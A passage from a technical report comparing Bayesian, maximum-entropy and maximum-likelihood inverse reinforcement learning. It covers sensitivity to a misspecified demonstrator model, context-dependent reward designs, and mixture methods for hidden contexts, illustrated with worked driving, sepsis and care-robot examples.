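The action-level model is the least restrictive of the three, since it gives the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action but chooses the best ones most often. Skalse and Abate note that a causal entropy demonstrator may not choose the best actions most often. In the three-route example, if the lone route is worth 0.3 and the two routes through the junction are worth 0, the lone route is the best choice. But the junction has a value of 0.69 under log-sum-exp, so the driver heads for it 60% of the time.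 An analyst using the max backup would infer that the lone route is worth 0.39 less than the others, and would wrongly recommend going to the junction.

The demonstrator that MLIRL assumes can fail the same condition. If the routes beyond the junction are worth 0 and −1 and the lone route is worth −0.1, the best plan is to go through the junction. But the Boltzmann average of the two routes beyond the junction is −0.27, so the driver takes the lone route 54% of the time.

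If an analyst fits each context separately, the inferred rewards still rank policies correctly within their own contexts even when β is wrong. However, the sizes of the rewards cannot be compared across contexts, as with the two roads. If the contexts share some weights, differences in noise between them can distort those weights, and the rankings may then be wrong.

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the analyst has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even small errors of this kind can do serious harm, although they had assumed in 2022 that the harm would be minor. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. For any error in the discount factor or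 the transition probabilities, however small, none of the models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

For example, suppose a driver is indifferent to a detour and takes it half the time. The driver's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.91. A reward of −910 for starting the detour and +1,000 one step later fits the data perfectly, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. With the driver's real discount factor, the later reward is worth only 900, so the detour has a net value of −10 and the driver would almost never take it. A reward of zero for both steps fits equally well, and it still predicts the driver's behaviour under the real discount factor. Whether the small error in the discount factor matters depends on which of these rewards the analyst's prior or features favour.

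Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can correspond to a very different reward. For example, a driver who goes fast 50.1% of the time has a reward difference of +0.004, and one who goes fast 49.9% of the time has −0.004. These rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, the maximum. But acting on the wrong one would lose the driver only 0.004 in reward per choice. The distance ignores the size of the reward, which makes sense when β is unknown but exaggerates how much a mistake matters in practice when the person is nearly indifferent.

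Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They show that in tasks with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who differs only slightly from the assumed model but leads the analyst to infer a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error. However, they consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because it has to deviate at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

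Their main theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the assumed action probabilities, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes, and the theorem requires it to be positive for every reward the analyst allows. Improving the model of the demonstrator then lowers the bound on the error in proportion.

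The bound can be very loose. For a choice between two actions, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when P is 50% but about 0.01 when P is 99%, so allowing rewards that imply 99% probabilities raises 2/c from 8 to about 200. Hong and colleagues also bound D for specific biases. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their upper limit on D is 11. By comparison, D is only 1.6 when a model assigns 99% probability to an action that is taken 50% of the time.

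Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, the analyst inferred the value of a distant goal from demonstrators who could stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the analyst assumed neither bias. In every grid, small differences between the real and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

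Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's position. Ten people played a version of the game and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the true demonstrator. The analyst's model was a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, the error in the inferred position fell. This is an easy test, because a mixture that contains more of the true policy must eventually become accurate. All the experiments also had only one unknown reward parameter, so large costs and gains could not cancel out as they do in the detour example.

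In their 2024 reply, Skalse and Abate object that the squared difference between parameters is a poor measure of error, since two small rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems, and to the condition on c. Hong and colleagues leave that condition largely unexamined, though they give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

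Skalse and Abate ask what an analyst can guarantee when nearly any reward is possible, while Hong and colleagues ask what tends to happen when only a few numbers are unknown. An analyst with a few well-chosen features is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues study. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward. An analyst who gives every state its own reward in every context is much less protected from those results.

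According to Skalse and Abate, an action-level or causal entropy model tolerates exactly those errors that leave the demonstrator behaving as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. The 2026 paper on transferable rewards adopts a similar condition, which covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task. It proves that, under this condition, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour. The drivers in the route and ice examples also behave as the wrong model predicts for some other reward, but that reward is off by 0.69 or 1.33 in one context and correct in the other, so the error looks like an effect of the context.

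Estimating the model of the demonstrator from the same demonstrations does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single dataset and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to recover both the reward and how the demonstrator chooses. The analyst needs outside information about the demonstrator, such as their choices in a task where the reward is already known.

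## Fitting the methods when the context is recorded

When the data record the context, all three methods can fit a reward that depends on it. The analyst has to choose features that allow this dependence and decide how much of the reward the contexts should share. Published studies often change these choices along with the inference method, so a method's apparent advantage may come from the features used with it.

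### Why context needs interaction features

If the context is added to the reward as just one more feature, the model predicts the same driving at all hours, like the pooled fit. Suppose this feature equals 1 during school hours and 0 at night, and has weight u. In a school-hours episode of T steps, it adds uT to the total reward of every possible trajectory. The trajectory-level model then multiplies the weight of every trajectory by exp(uT). The sum that normalises these weights changes by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. In an action-level model, the feature adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action, so the action probabilities do not change either.

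An analyst can't see the problem in the output. MLIRL leaves u at its random starting value because the gradient for u is zero, and Bayesian IRL returns the prior for u unchanged. In maximum-entropy IRL, the observed and expected totals of the feature match for every value of u, as long as the model uses the same mix of contexts as the data. If the analyst reported u as the driver's dislike of school hours, the number would be arbitrary.

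If episodes differ in length, u no longer cancels, because longer trajectories collect it more often. With u = −0.5, a route that takes two extra steps loses 1 more unit of reward in school hours than at night. This might describe a driver who is in a hurry in the morning, but u still cannot change how attractive speed itself is.

For that, the context has to multiply something that the driver's choices affect:

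R = w₁ × fast + w₂ × (fast × school hours)

The product is an interaction feature. With β = 1, fitting the driver's twenty choices gives w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ = −3.58. The reward difference is then 1.39 at night and −2.20 in school hours (1.39 − 3.58, allowing for rounding), the same as in the separate fits.

How the analyst encodes the context also affects which preferences the model can describe. If the analyst uses one indicator for each context and multiplies every indicator by every reward feature, this is the same as fitting a separate reward to each context. If the analyst instead multiplies speed by the hour as a number, the preference for speed has to rise or fall steadily through the day. That model cannot describe a driver who slows down at 8:00 and 15:00 but not at noon.

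### Separate, mapped and linked rewards

Interaction features let the reward vary with context, but the analyst still has to decide whether and how to use data from one context to estimate the reward in another. One option is to give each context its own reward. Another is to learn a shared mapping from a description of the context to the reward weights. A third is to treat each context's weights as draws from a common distribution (a hierarchical prior) and estimate that distribution along with the weights.

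| Design | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Maximum-likelihood IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | Independent priors and a posterior for each context | Match the feature expectations within each context | Maximise the likelihood of each context on its own |
| Shared mapping | Put a prior on the mapping and sample it | Match the totals of the context-feature products | Follow the gradient of the joint likelihood in the mapping |
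| Hierarchical prior | Sample the rewards and their common distribution together | Penalise each context's distance from common weights | Penalise each context's distance from common weights |

Separate rewards need the fewest assumptions and the most data, and they can't be used to predict choices in a new context, whereas a shared mapping can. Suppose the analyst describes each context by its number of pedestrians, coded as 0 at night and 1 in school hours. For an evening coded 0.5, the mapping gives a reward difference of 1.39 − 3.58 × 0.5 = −0.40, so the driver is predicted to go fast 40% of the time. No recorded choice directly supports this figure, which assumes that the preference changes linearly between the two contexts.

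All three methods can fit a linear mapping from context to reward weights with little extra work. If g is the gradient for the reward weights in one context, the gradient for the mapping is the product of g with each element of the context's description, summed over contexts. When there are more contexts than elements in the description, this sum can be zero even if the model fits badly in every context. An analyst using maximum-entropy IRL should therefore check that the feature expectations match in each context, not just on average.

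### A prior that links contexts

Suppose a driver's records from many school streets show reward differences that are roughly normal, with mean m = −2 and standard deviation τ = 0.5. On a new street, the driver goes fast in one of two choices. Fitted alone, these two choices give a difference of 0. With the other streets as a prior, the MAP estimate for k fast choices out of n satisfies

k − n P(fast) = (d − m) / τ²

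and the solution is d = −1.82. The driver still appears to prefer going slowly, since two choices are weak evidence against many streets. With twenty choices, split evenly, the estimate would be −0.92. If the streets varied more, with τ = 2, the original two choices would be enough to move it to −0.68.

A street with no recorded choices gets the group's distribution. Its central 95% runs from about −2.98 to −1.02, so we expect the driver to go fast between 5% and 26% of the time. The unconnected prior in the Bayesian section gave a wider range for rain, from 12% to 88%.

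In practice m and τ are unknown, and the methods differ in how they deal with this. Maximising the joint density over the street rewards, m and τ fails, because the density grows without limit as all the rewards approach m and τ approaches zero, which would make every street identical. A Bayesian analyst avoids this by averaging over τ, while an analyst who uses a penalty has to choose its strength another way, for example by testing predictions on held-out choices. With only two contexts, the data contain very little information about τ, so the prior largely determines how much the contexts share.

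Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, developed this design for demonstrations of several tasks, or of one task by several experts with different preferences. Their likelihood is the action-level model with optimal Q-values, and β has a gamma prior. The rewards have a Dirichlet prior, so they are non-negative and sum to 1 over the states. Fixing the total separates the reward from β. It also partly determines in advance how the model explains a context in which the driver acts less consistently, because the reward cannot shrink as a whole and β has to absorb much of the change.

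Their simplest algorithm estimates the posterior by sampling from the prior:

1. Draw a common distribution for the rewards and one for β.
2. For each task, draw a reward and a β from these distributions, solve the MDP and compute the probability of the demonstration.
3. Multiply the probabilities across tasks to get the weight of the draw.
4. Repeat many times and take the weighted average of the rewards for each task.

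The multiplication makes this algorithm impractical when there are many tasks. If one draw in 100 suits each task, only about one in ten billion suits five tasks at once. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also suggest MCMC samplers, which can keep a good reward for one task while changing the reward for another.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the action-level model awkward and hard to justify, so they propose instead putting a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimal value. Their method first infers a distribution over policies from the demonstrations, without using rewards. It then gives a candidate reward more weight if the inferred policies would lose little value under it. For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the expected error in the estimated values. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 sampled policies, the bound is 0.35, on values that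 can reach 10.

A hierarchical prior of this kind does not use descriptions of the contexts, so it pulls the reward for a motorway at night towards the average just as strongly as the reward for a street with a school on it. An analyst who has a description of each context can combine the designs, using the mapping to set the mean reward for each context and the prior to control how far the context's reward may depart from that mean.

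### A mapping learned from optimal demonstrators

Belogolovsky and colleagues study the shared mapping in the contextual MDP from the opening section. In their linear version, the reward weights are f(c) = cᵀW, where the matrix W has one row for each element of the context c and one column for each reward feature. The elements of c are non-negative and sum to 1, so each context's reward and transitions are weighted averages of those of a few basic contexts.

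They choose W to minimise

Loss(W) = E [ max f(c) · (μ(π, c) − μ\*(c)) ]

where the expectation is over contexts and the maximum is over policies π. The vector μ(π, c) contains the feature expectations of π in context c, and μ\*(c) contains the demonstrator's. The loss is the amount by which the best policy for the inferred reward beats the demonstrator, measured by the inferred reward itself. It is never negative, and it is zero when the demonstrator is optimal in every context.

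The loss is convex but has kinks, because the best policy changes abruptly as W changes. Belogolovsky and colleagues therefore use a subgradient, which serves as a gradient where a convex function has no unique slope:

1. Take a context c and solve its MDP for the policy that is best under the current W.
2. Subtract the demonstrator's feature expectations from those of this policy.
3. Multiply the result by each element of c to get the subgradient.
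4. Move W a small step in the opposite direction and rescale it.

The update lowers the weight of any feature that the computed policy collects more of than the demonstrator does. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the same comparison, but with a stochastic policy instead of the optimal one. The method that uses this update has no prior, entropy term or likelihood, so it is not one of the three compared here.

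It also has no model of mistakes, which matters for a demonstrator like the driver. Suppose half the choices come from each context and W contains one weight for speed in school hours and one for speed at night. If the school weight is negative, the best choice in school hours is always to go slow, and the driver's one fast choice in ten produces a loss of 0.1 times the size of the weight. If the night weight is positive, the two slow choices in ten produce a loss of 0.2 times the size of that weight. The rescaling in step 4 rules out setting both weights to zero, which would remove the loss, but among weights with a combined length of 1, the loss is lowest when the school weight is −1 and the night weight is 0. The fitted driver is therefore indifferent between fast and slow at night, although the real driver went fast 80% of the time.

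If the demonstrators are optimal, the procedure converges with only one demonstration per context. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T updates falls in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantees a low loss, but the procedure may not find the true W, because a constant reward also has zero loss.

Existing IRL methods can handle the same problem if the analyst adds the context to the state and uses the products of context and state features. Belogolovsky and colleagues tried this with an earlier feature-matching algorithm on a grid of 12 positions. They concluded that the approach is inefficient because its time per iteration grew with the number of contexts, while their own algorithm's stayed constant. But when the context is fixed, the enlarged MDP consists of the separate blocks that Hallak and colleagues described. An analyst can solve one block per update, as Belogolovsky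 and colleagues' algorithm does, and still use any of the three methods. The extra time comes from solving every block at once, which the older methods don't require.

### Unseen contexts and sepsis patients

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the mapping on contexts outside the training data. In a driving simulator, the context set how much priority to give speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so an ambulance, unlike a bus, might leave the road. The learned policies approached the demonstrator's value in new contexts.

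They then built a simulator of sepsis treatment from hospital records and used it to compare the mapping with behavioural cloning, which predicts the action from the state and context without inferring a reward. Cloning matched the training actions almost perfectly but needed far more patients before it did well on new ones. Belogolovsky and colleagues explain that a small change in context changes the value of a policy smoothly but can abruptly change which action is best. A reward can therefore be easier to generalise than a policy.

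With a linear reward, the analyst can also choose actions in a new context without solving its MDP. The analyst stores the feature expectations of the policies for old contexts, multiplies them by the new weights and takes the action with the highest resulting Q-value. If the transitions do not depend on the context, the value lost is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest old context. In the simulator, this shortcut did about as well as solving each new MDP.

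The final test used real records of 14,591 patients, divided into four-hour steps. The context consisted of seven facts about each patient, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The task was to predict which of five dose ranges of blood-pressure drugs doctors chose for patients in the test set. A neural-network mapping was right 83.7% of the time, behavioural cloning 73.1% and the linear mapping 45.2%. The linear mapping had about 35,000 weights because there were 5,005 reward features, so a lack of parameters does not explain its poor result.

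Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that doctors adapt treatment to the patient, and add that two earlier methods scored 80% and 79% on similar data. The result is weaker evidence that doctors adapt treatment than it appears, because all three of their models received the context, so the differences between them cannot measure how much it helped. A direct test would fit the same neural network without the seven facts. Predicting doses also doesn't establish that the inferred reward is correct, since the doctors' true reward is unknown.

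### Sharing parts of a reward

When a context has several components, learning a separate reward for every combination soon becomes impractical. Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into small neural networks, one for each value of each component, and connect them in a graph. For a car, one network might represent driving on the left and another turning right. The reward for turning right in a country that drives on the left is computed using both networks, so demonstrations of other turns in that country, and of right turns elsewhere, help train them. In their example, four components with 20, 30, 10 and 20 values form 120,000 combinations. Gao and colleagues count 1,250 sets of parameters for this design, although their formula gives 1,230.

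Their experiments compare reward designs unusually cleanly, because the main methods share a maximum-entropy likelihood and the context labels. In a realistic driving simulator, they measured how far the predicted paths were from the demonstrated ones:

| Reward design | Full routes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| One network that takes the label as an input | 0.713 m | 2.248 m |
| Nearly separate rewards for each context | 0.542 m | 0.434 m |
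| Shared networks | 0.440 m | 0.234 m |

At intersections, where the driver's intention matters most, separating the contexts reduced the error by about four-fifths. Sharing parts between the contexts then reduced the remaining error by almost half. On a simple grid with only one context component, sharing made almost no difference, as expected when there is little to share.

Gao and colleagues also tested the original linear form of maximum-entropy IRL on smaller tasks, with the context label appended to the input. It did badly, especially at a simulated junction with two traffic rules and three intentions. A fixed label cancels out of a linear reward, so this model could not have used the context, and its poor results are evidence about the features rather than about maximum entropy.

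The same caution applies to one of the few studies that ran all three methods on a task with context, *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Its model has a separate reward for each social norm, such as serving a particular guest. A neural network scores each norm from the state and context, and the scores sum to 1. The model uses these scores to combine the norms' Q-values, then chooses actions by the action-level formula. Guo and colleagues fit the rewards and the network together by maximum likelihood.

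This design greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. In one task, a waiter crosses a 15×15 room to the kitchen, serving guests who want something and avoiding the rest. If each of five guests may or may not want service, there are 32 contexts, and combining them with the 225 positions gives 7,200 states. By Guo and colleagues' formula, the computation in a planning round grows with the square of the number of states, so solving six 225-state problems, one for each guest and one for the kitchen, takes about 170 times less computation than solving the large one. However, each small problem assumes that its norm will stay in force, so a waiter who stands near a guest in anticipation of an order would not fit the model.

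In the other task, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should visit a supply point only if the runner stops there. With one guest or one supply point, the new method and all three standard ones learned to help every time. However, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood IRL did not learn to stay away from the supply point when the runner passed by, a mistake the new method never made. As the number of guests or supply points grew, the running time of all three standard methods grew exponentially, while that of the new method grew linearly. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the new method only with Bayesian IRL in the larger tasks. Bayesian IRL also solved the waiter task with five guests, but with five supply points it was worse than the new method at helping the runner, even with 500 demonstrations.

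These results favour the modular reward over a large state space, but they offer little evidence about the three ways of inferring a reward. The new method is a maximum-likelihood method. A model with a single weight for being at the supply point, and no interaction with the runner's needs, would also go there whether or not the runner stops. Comparing the inference methods would require giving all of them the same modular reward.

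Forsey-Smerek and colleagues share even more across contexts, since only the features change. To learn how the context changes each feature, they show a person two states and ask which one better respects that feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether the two are equal. A small neural network then learns an adjusted version of the feature from the answers. They learn the weights from further comparisons, in which the person says which state they prefer overall.

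In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the method matched the accuracy of the alternatives with a tenth as many preference questions. Its advantage reached 15% with only five to ten of these questions. The gains were largest when the context affected one feature, because all 100 of the method's preliminary questions could be about that feature, while the alternatives had to learn which one it was. The advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features. The adjusted features also sometimes varied when they should have been constant, such as when the stove was off.

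In the study with twelve people, ratings of the learned features improved significantly between 25 and 50 questions but levelled off after that. The method learns from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so it is not a direct alternative to the three in this report. However, any of the three could use its adjusted features, which are in effect interaction features that a person has helped to design.

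### One demonstration of a new context

A new context sometimes comes with a demonstration instead of a description. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) train one neural network to summarise a demonstration as a context variable m, and another to compute a reward from the state, the action and m. This is meta-learning, in which a model uses experience with many tasks to learn a new one from very little data. The training demonstrations have no context labels, a difficulty the next section discusses.

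Yu and colleagues' method builds on adversarial IRL and its maximum-entropy model. On its own, the reward network could ignore the context variable m and learn a single reward for all contexts. To keep the reward connected to m, they add a training term that favours behaviour from which m can be recovered.

In one test, the researchers gave a single demonstration of a point reaching a goal in a maze, then moved the barrier to the other side. The policy learned from the original tasks scored −28.9 because it kept heading for the old gap. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. Ordinary adversarial IRL, which pooled all the tasks, learned what Yu and colleagues call an "average" reward, and a policy trained on that scored −29.1. On a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs, a policy trained on the contextual reward scored 152.6, well above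 the −76.2 for the pooled reward but well below the expert's 331.2. The demonstration thus identified the goal well enough for the agent to find a new way of reaching it.

### The care robot

An experiment with a simulated care robot appears to show a more basic limit of IRL. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe a robot that should give care only while a person consents. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal. The robot has to act on the last signal until the next one arrives. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six states.

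In each of 500 trials, Kasenberg and colleagues generated 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each from a planner that followed the rule. They focused on Ng and Russell's original algorithm, ran a standard software implementation of IRL and used one reward feature for each state. In every trial, the resulting robot took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps. They attribute this to the Markov assumption, because the right action depends on the last signal but the state contains a signal only when it occurs.

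The published set-up does not support this explanation, because the state also records the last action. A robot that starts without giving care can always follow the rule by obeying any signal and otherwise repeating its last action. When no signal has arrived since the last step, consent is still in force if the robot gave care at that step and still absent if it did not. This policy uses only the current state, so it is Markov.

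A reward can also make the policy optimal by giving the robot 1 for the action that the policy prescribes in each state and 0 for the other. The robot's actions do not affect future signals, and it can earn 1 in every state, so following the policy is always best. This reward depends on both the state and the action, which Kasenberg and colleagues' own definition of an MDP allows.

Their features do not. With one feature per state, the reward is R(s), and an action matters only through the next state. The next signal is random and independent of the current state, while the record of the last action depends only on what the robot does now. The Q-value is therefore

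Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ G(a)

where G(a) is the expected value of the next state after action a. The difference between giving care and withholding it is γ [G(care) − G(no care)], which is the same in all six states. Depending on the weights, the best policy is always to give care or never to give it, unless the two actions are equally good everywhere, in which case the reward offers no guidance.

The reported errors fit this account. Over 30 steps, a robot that always gives care would be wrong about 57% of the time on average, and one that never does about 43%. With 900 steps per trial, chance variation would spread the error rates of 500 such trials over roughly 30% to 70%.

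This is the same mistake as adding school hours to the driver's reward as a separate feature, because the signal has to interact with the action. Changing the inference method would not help. If the reward depends only on the state, none of the three methods can make the difference between the actions vary across states. With state-action features, all three could represent the correct behaviour, although maximum likelihood would need a penalty or a prior because the demonstrator never errs.

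Kasenberg and colleagues make a stronger argument about memory in general. The last action can replace the last signal only if the robot makes no mistakes. Suppose it carries out the wrong action in 5% of steps. A robot that remembers the signal is wrong 5% of the time. One that repeats its last action also repeats its errors until the next signal, so it is wrong about 18% of the time.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the person's current preference to the state would solve this problem, but they object that designers often cannot know in advance which part of the history a norm will depend on, and that storing the whole history is impractical. Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "give care until the person withdraws consent". The rule also determines which events the agent has to remember. They did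 not report using norm inference to recover the consent rule, and they expect the search to take a long time.

The objection applies to recorded contexts too, because the relevant fact may appear only earlier in the record. In one of Benac and colleagues' navigation tasks, the demonstrator makes two successive decisions, going left at both or right at both. The first choice predicts the second, but a model given only the current position cannot use the first choice.

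## Fitting the methods when the context is hidden

Without context labels, the analyst has to work out both which demonstrations share a context and what reward each group reflects. The analyst could fit each context as in the previous section if the labels were known, and could use Bayes' theorem to infer the labels if the rewards were known. Most methods for hidden contexts therefore alternate between the two tasks.

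### A mixture of rewards

Suppose there are K contexts, and context k produces a share ρₖ of the demonstrations and has reward weights wₖ. An unlabelled demonstration τ then has probability

P(τ) = Σ ρₖ P(τ | wₖ)

where the sum runs over the contexts. This is a mixture model, and any of the three methods can supply P(τ | wₖ). Bayesian IRL and MLIRL multiply action probabilities, and maximum-entropy IRL uses the probability of the trajectory under its own model. If the transition probabilities are the same in every context, they cancel when the analyst compares contexts. If they differ, the outcomes are evidence too, and a skid suggests an icy day whatever the driver chose.

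The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is Σᵢ ln Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ | wₖ). The logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per context, so the analyst cannot simply fit each context alone. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solve this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for missing data. Let zᵢₖ be the probability, under the current estimates, that demonstration i came from context k:

zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ | wₖ) / Σ ρⱼ P(τᵢ | wⱼ)

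Now hold these probabilities fixed and let ρ and w change. Because the logarithm is concave, the log-likelihood is always at least

Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ [ln ρₖ + ln P(τᵢ | wₖ) − ln zᵢₖ]

and the two are equal at the current estimates. Any change that raises this lower bound therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Unlike the log-likelihood, the bound has separate terms for the shares and for each context's weights. EM repeats two steps:

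1. Expectation: compute every zᵢₖ from the current shares and weights.
2. Maximisation: set ρₖ to the average of zᵢₖ over the demonstrations, then find wₖ by running MLIRL on all the demonstrations, with zᵢₖ as the trajectory weights.

MLIRL needs no changes, since it already accepts fractional weights. In maximum-entropy IRL, step 2 matches each context's expected features to the average features of the demonstrations, weighted by zᵢₖ. A Bayesian analyst can add the log-prior to the bound to get a MAP estimate, or alternate between sampling the labels and the rewards.

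For example, suppose a demonstration contains three choices, each with probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.4 under another. With equal shares, the probability that it came from the first context is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³) = 0.729 / 0.793 = 0.92

A single choice would give 0.69, and ten would give 0.9997. The result also depends on each context's share of the demonstrations. If only a tenth came from the first context, the three choices would give 0.56.

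For example, suppose the driver's twenty choices come as two unlabelled trips of ten, one with a single fast choice and one with eight. The analyst starts by guessing that the driver goes fast 30% of the time in one context and 60% in the other, and that the two contexts are equally common. The slow trip then belongs to the 30% context with probability 0.987, and the fast trip to the 60% context with probability 0.988. Refitting with these probabilities as weights changes the rates to 10.8% and 79.1%, and another round brings them to 10% and 80%, the same as the fits with labels. The log-likelihood is −9.64, compared with −8.25 when the labels are known. It is lower by 2 ln 2 because the analyst doesn't know which trip belongs to which context.

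EM works here only because the choices are grouped into trips. If the choices were shuffled into a single list, any two contexts with an average rate of 45% would fit equally well, and EM's result would depend on the starting guess.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose how to act after a new demonstration by computing its context probabilities and using them to weight an average of the contexts' rewards. The optimal policy for this average has the highest expected reward, for the same reason as with the posterior mean in Bayesian IRL. But the average is meaningful only if the rewards share a scale. Suppose the reward for fast is 0.5 higher than for slow in a context with probability 0.92. In the other context, the reward for slow is 6.9 higher, because the driver never went fast and gradient ascent ran for 1,000 steps. The average then favours slow by 0.09 because of an arbitrary step limit,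 even though fast has the higher reward in the far more probable context.

### Two experts and four driving styles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested EM on a 5×5 grid with puddles. Five demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed for five contexts, and EM returned two distinct policies and three duplicates of those. It assigned the unambiguous paths to the right expert and divided the ambiguous ones between contexts. After one round, for example, one path had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the expert who avoided puddles.

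The copies do not harm prediction, because two contexts with the same reward behave like one with their combined share. They do inflate the number of contexts, so the analyst should compare the fitted policies before reporting how many motives the demonstrators had.

The second test used a simulated three-lane highway where cars could also leave the road. One person imitated four driving styles. "Safe" avoided both collisions and the roadside, "Student" avoided only collisions, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car without regard for staying on the road. The recordings lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, and EM fitted six contexts. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven learning methods in the maximisation step and scored each resulting policy by the reward for the "Student" style. MLIRL and maximum-entropy IRL did best.

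EM with either of these also beat two simpler approaches. One learned only from the new trajectory, and the other pooled all the recordings as if they came from one driver. This is direct evidence against pooling, though it comes from one person's imitations and a test on one style. The experiment left out Bayesian IRL, so we can't use it to rank all three methods.

### Dependence on the starting point

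EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local peak. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, measured how much the starting values matter in a grid where agents with three different goals preferred different types of ground. They compared random starting values with a warm start, which groups the demonstrations by their feature totals and fits a reward to each group before running EM. The table shows averages over 100 random grids. A clustering error of 0 is perfect, and value loss compares the learned rewards with the true ones after pairing them up.

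| Start | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Warm | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The warm start did as well as having the labels. Snoswell and colleagues stress that the random starts lost much more value even though their likelihoods were nearly as good. But if the likelihoods are averages per demonstration, as their size suggests, a gap of 0.4 adds up to 40 over 100 demonstrations. Running EM from several random points and keeping the most likely result may therefore work better than the average results suggest.

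They prove that when the contexts form well-separated groups in feature space, the warm start is near-optimal, in the sense that another round of EM would barely change the assignments. This guarantees a start near a fixed point of EM, but not necessarily near the best one.

The assumption that groups are separate is also doubtful in real data. For taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments, the warm start cut the average running time from 198 to 68 minutes without improving the likelihood. A less computationally intensive version, which uses each group's average features as its starting reward weights, saved no time there. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the groups.

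### An unknown number of contexts

EM requires the analyst to choose K. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), instead use a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. A demonstration's prior probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and its prior probability of starting a new one is proportional to a constant α. If eleven other demonstrations form groups of seven and four and α is 1, the demonstration joins the larger group with probability 7/12, joins the smaller with probability 4/12, and starts a new group with probability 1/12.

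The sampler alternates between assignments and rewards:

1. For each demonstration, propose a group with the probabilities above, drawing a reward from the prior if the group is new. Accept the move with probability equal to the demonstration's likelihood under the proposed reward divided by its likelihood under the current one, or with certainty if this exceeds 1.
2. For each group, propose a new reward by taking a small step up the gradient of the log-posterior and adding random noise. Accept or reject it by a rule like PolicyWalk's.

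A group disappears when its last demonstration moves to another group, so the number of groups adjusts to the data. The analyst still influences this number through the choice of α. With α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about three for 12 demonstrations and five for 100. The reward prior also matters, because a new group's reward is drawn at random from it and has to fit at least one demonstration reasonably well.

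Choi and Kim compared the method with EM and MLIRL on a simulated highway. Three drivers had different preferences for lanes, speeds and collisions, and each provided three demonstrations.

| Method | Groups found | Value loss | Value loss on a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian fit to each demonstration | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
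| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the analyst gave it the correct number of contexts, K. It often put two drivers in the same group, and the resulting reward was much worse than the rewards from fitting each demonstration alone. With extra groups, it could separate the drivers. When K is unknown, it is therefore better to guess high and merge duplicate groups afterwards.

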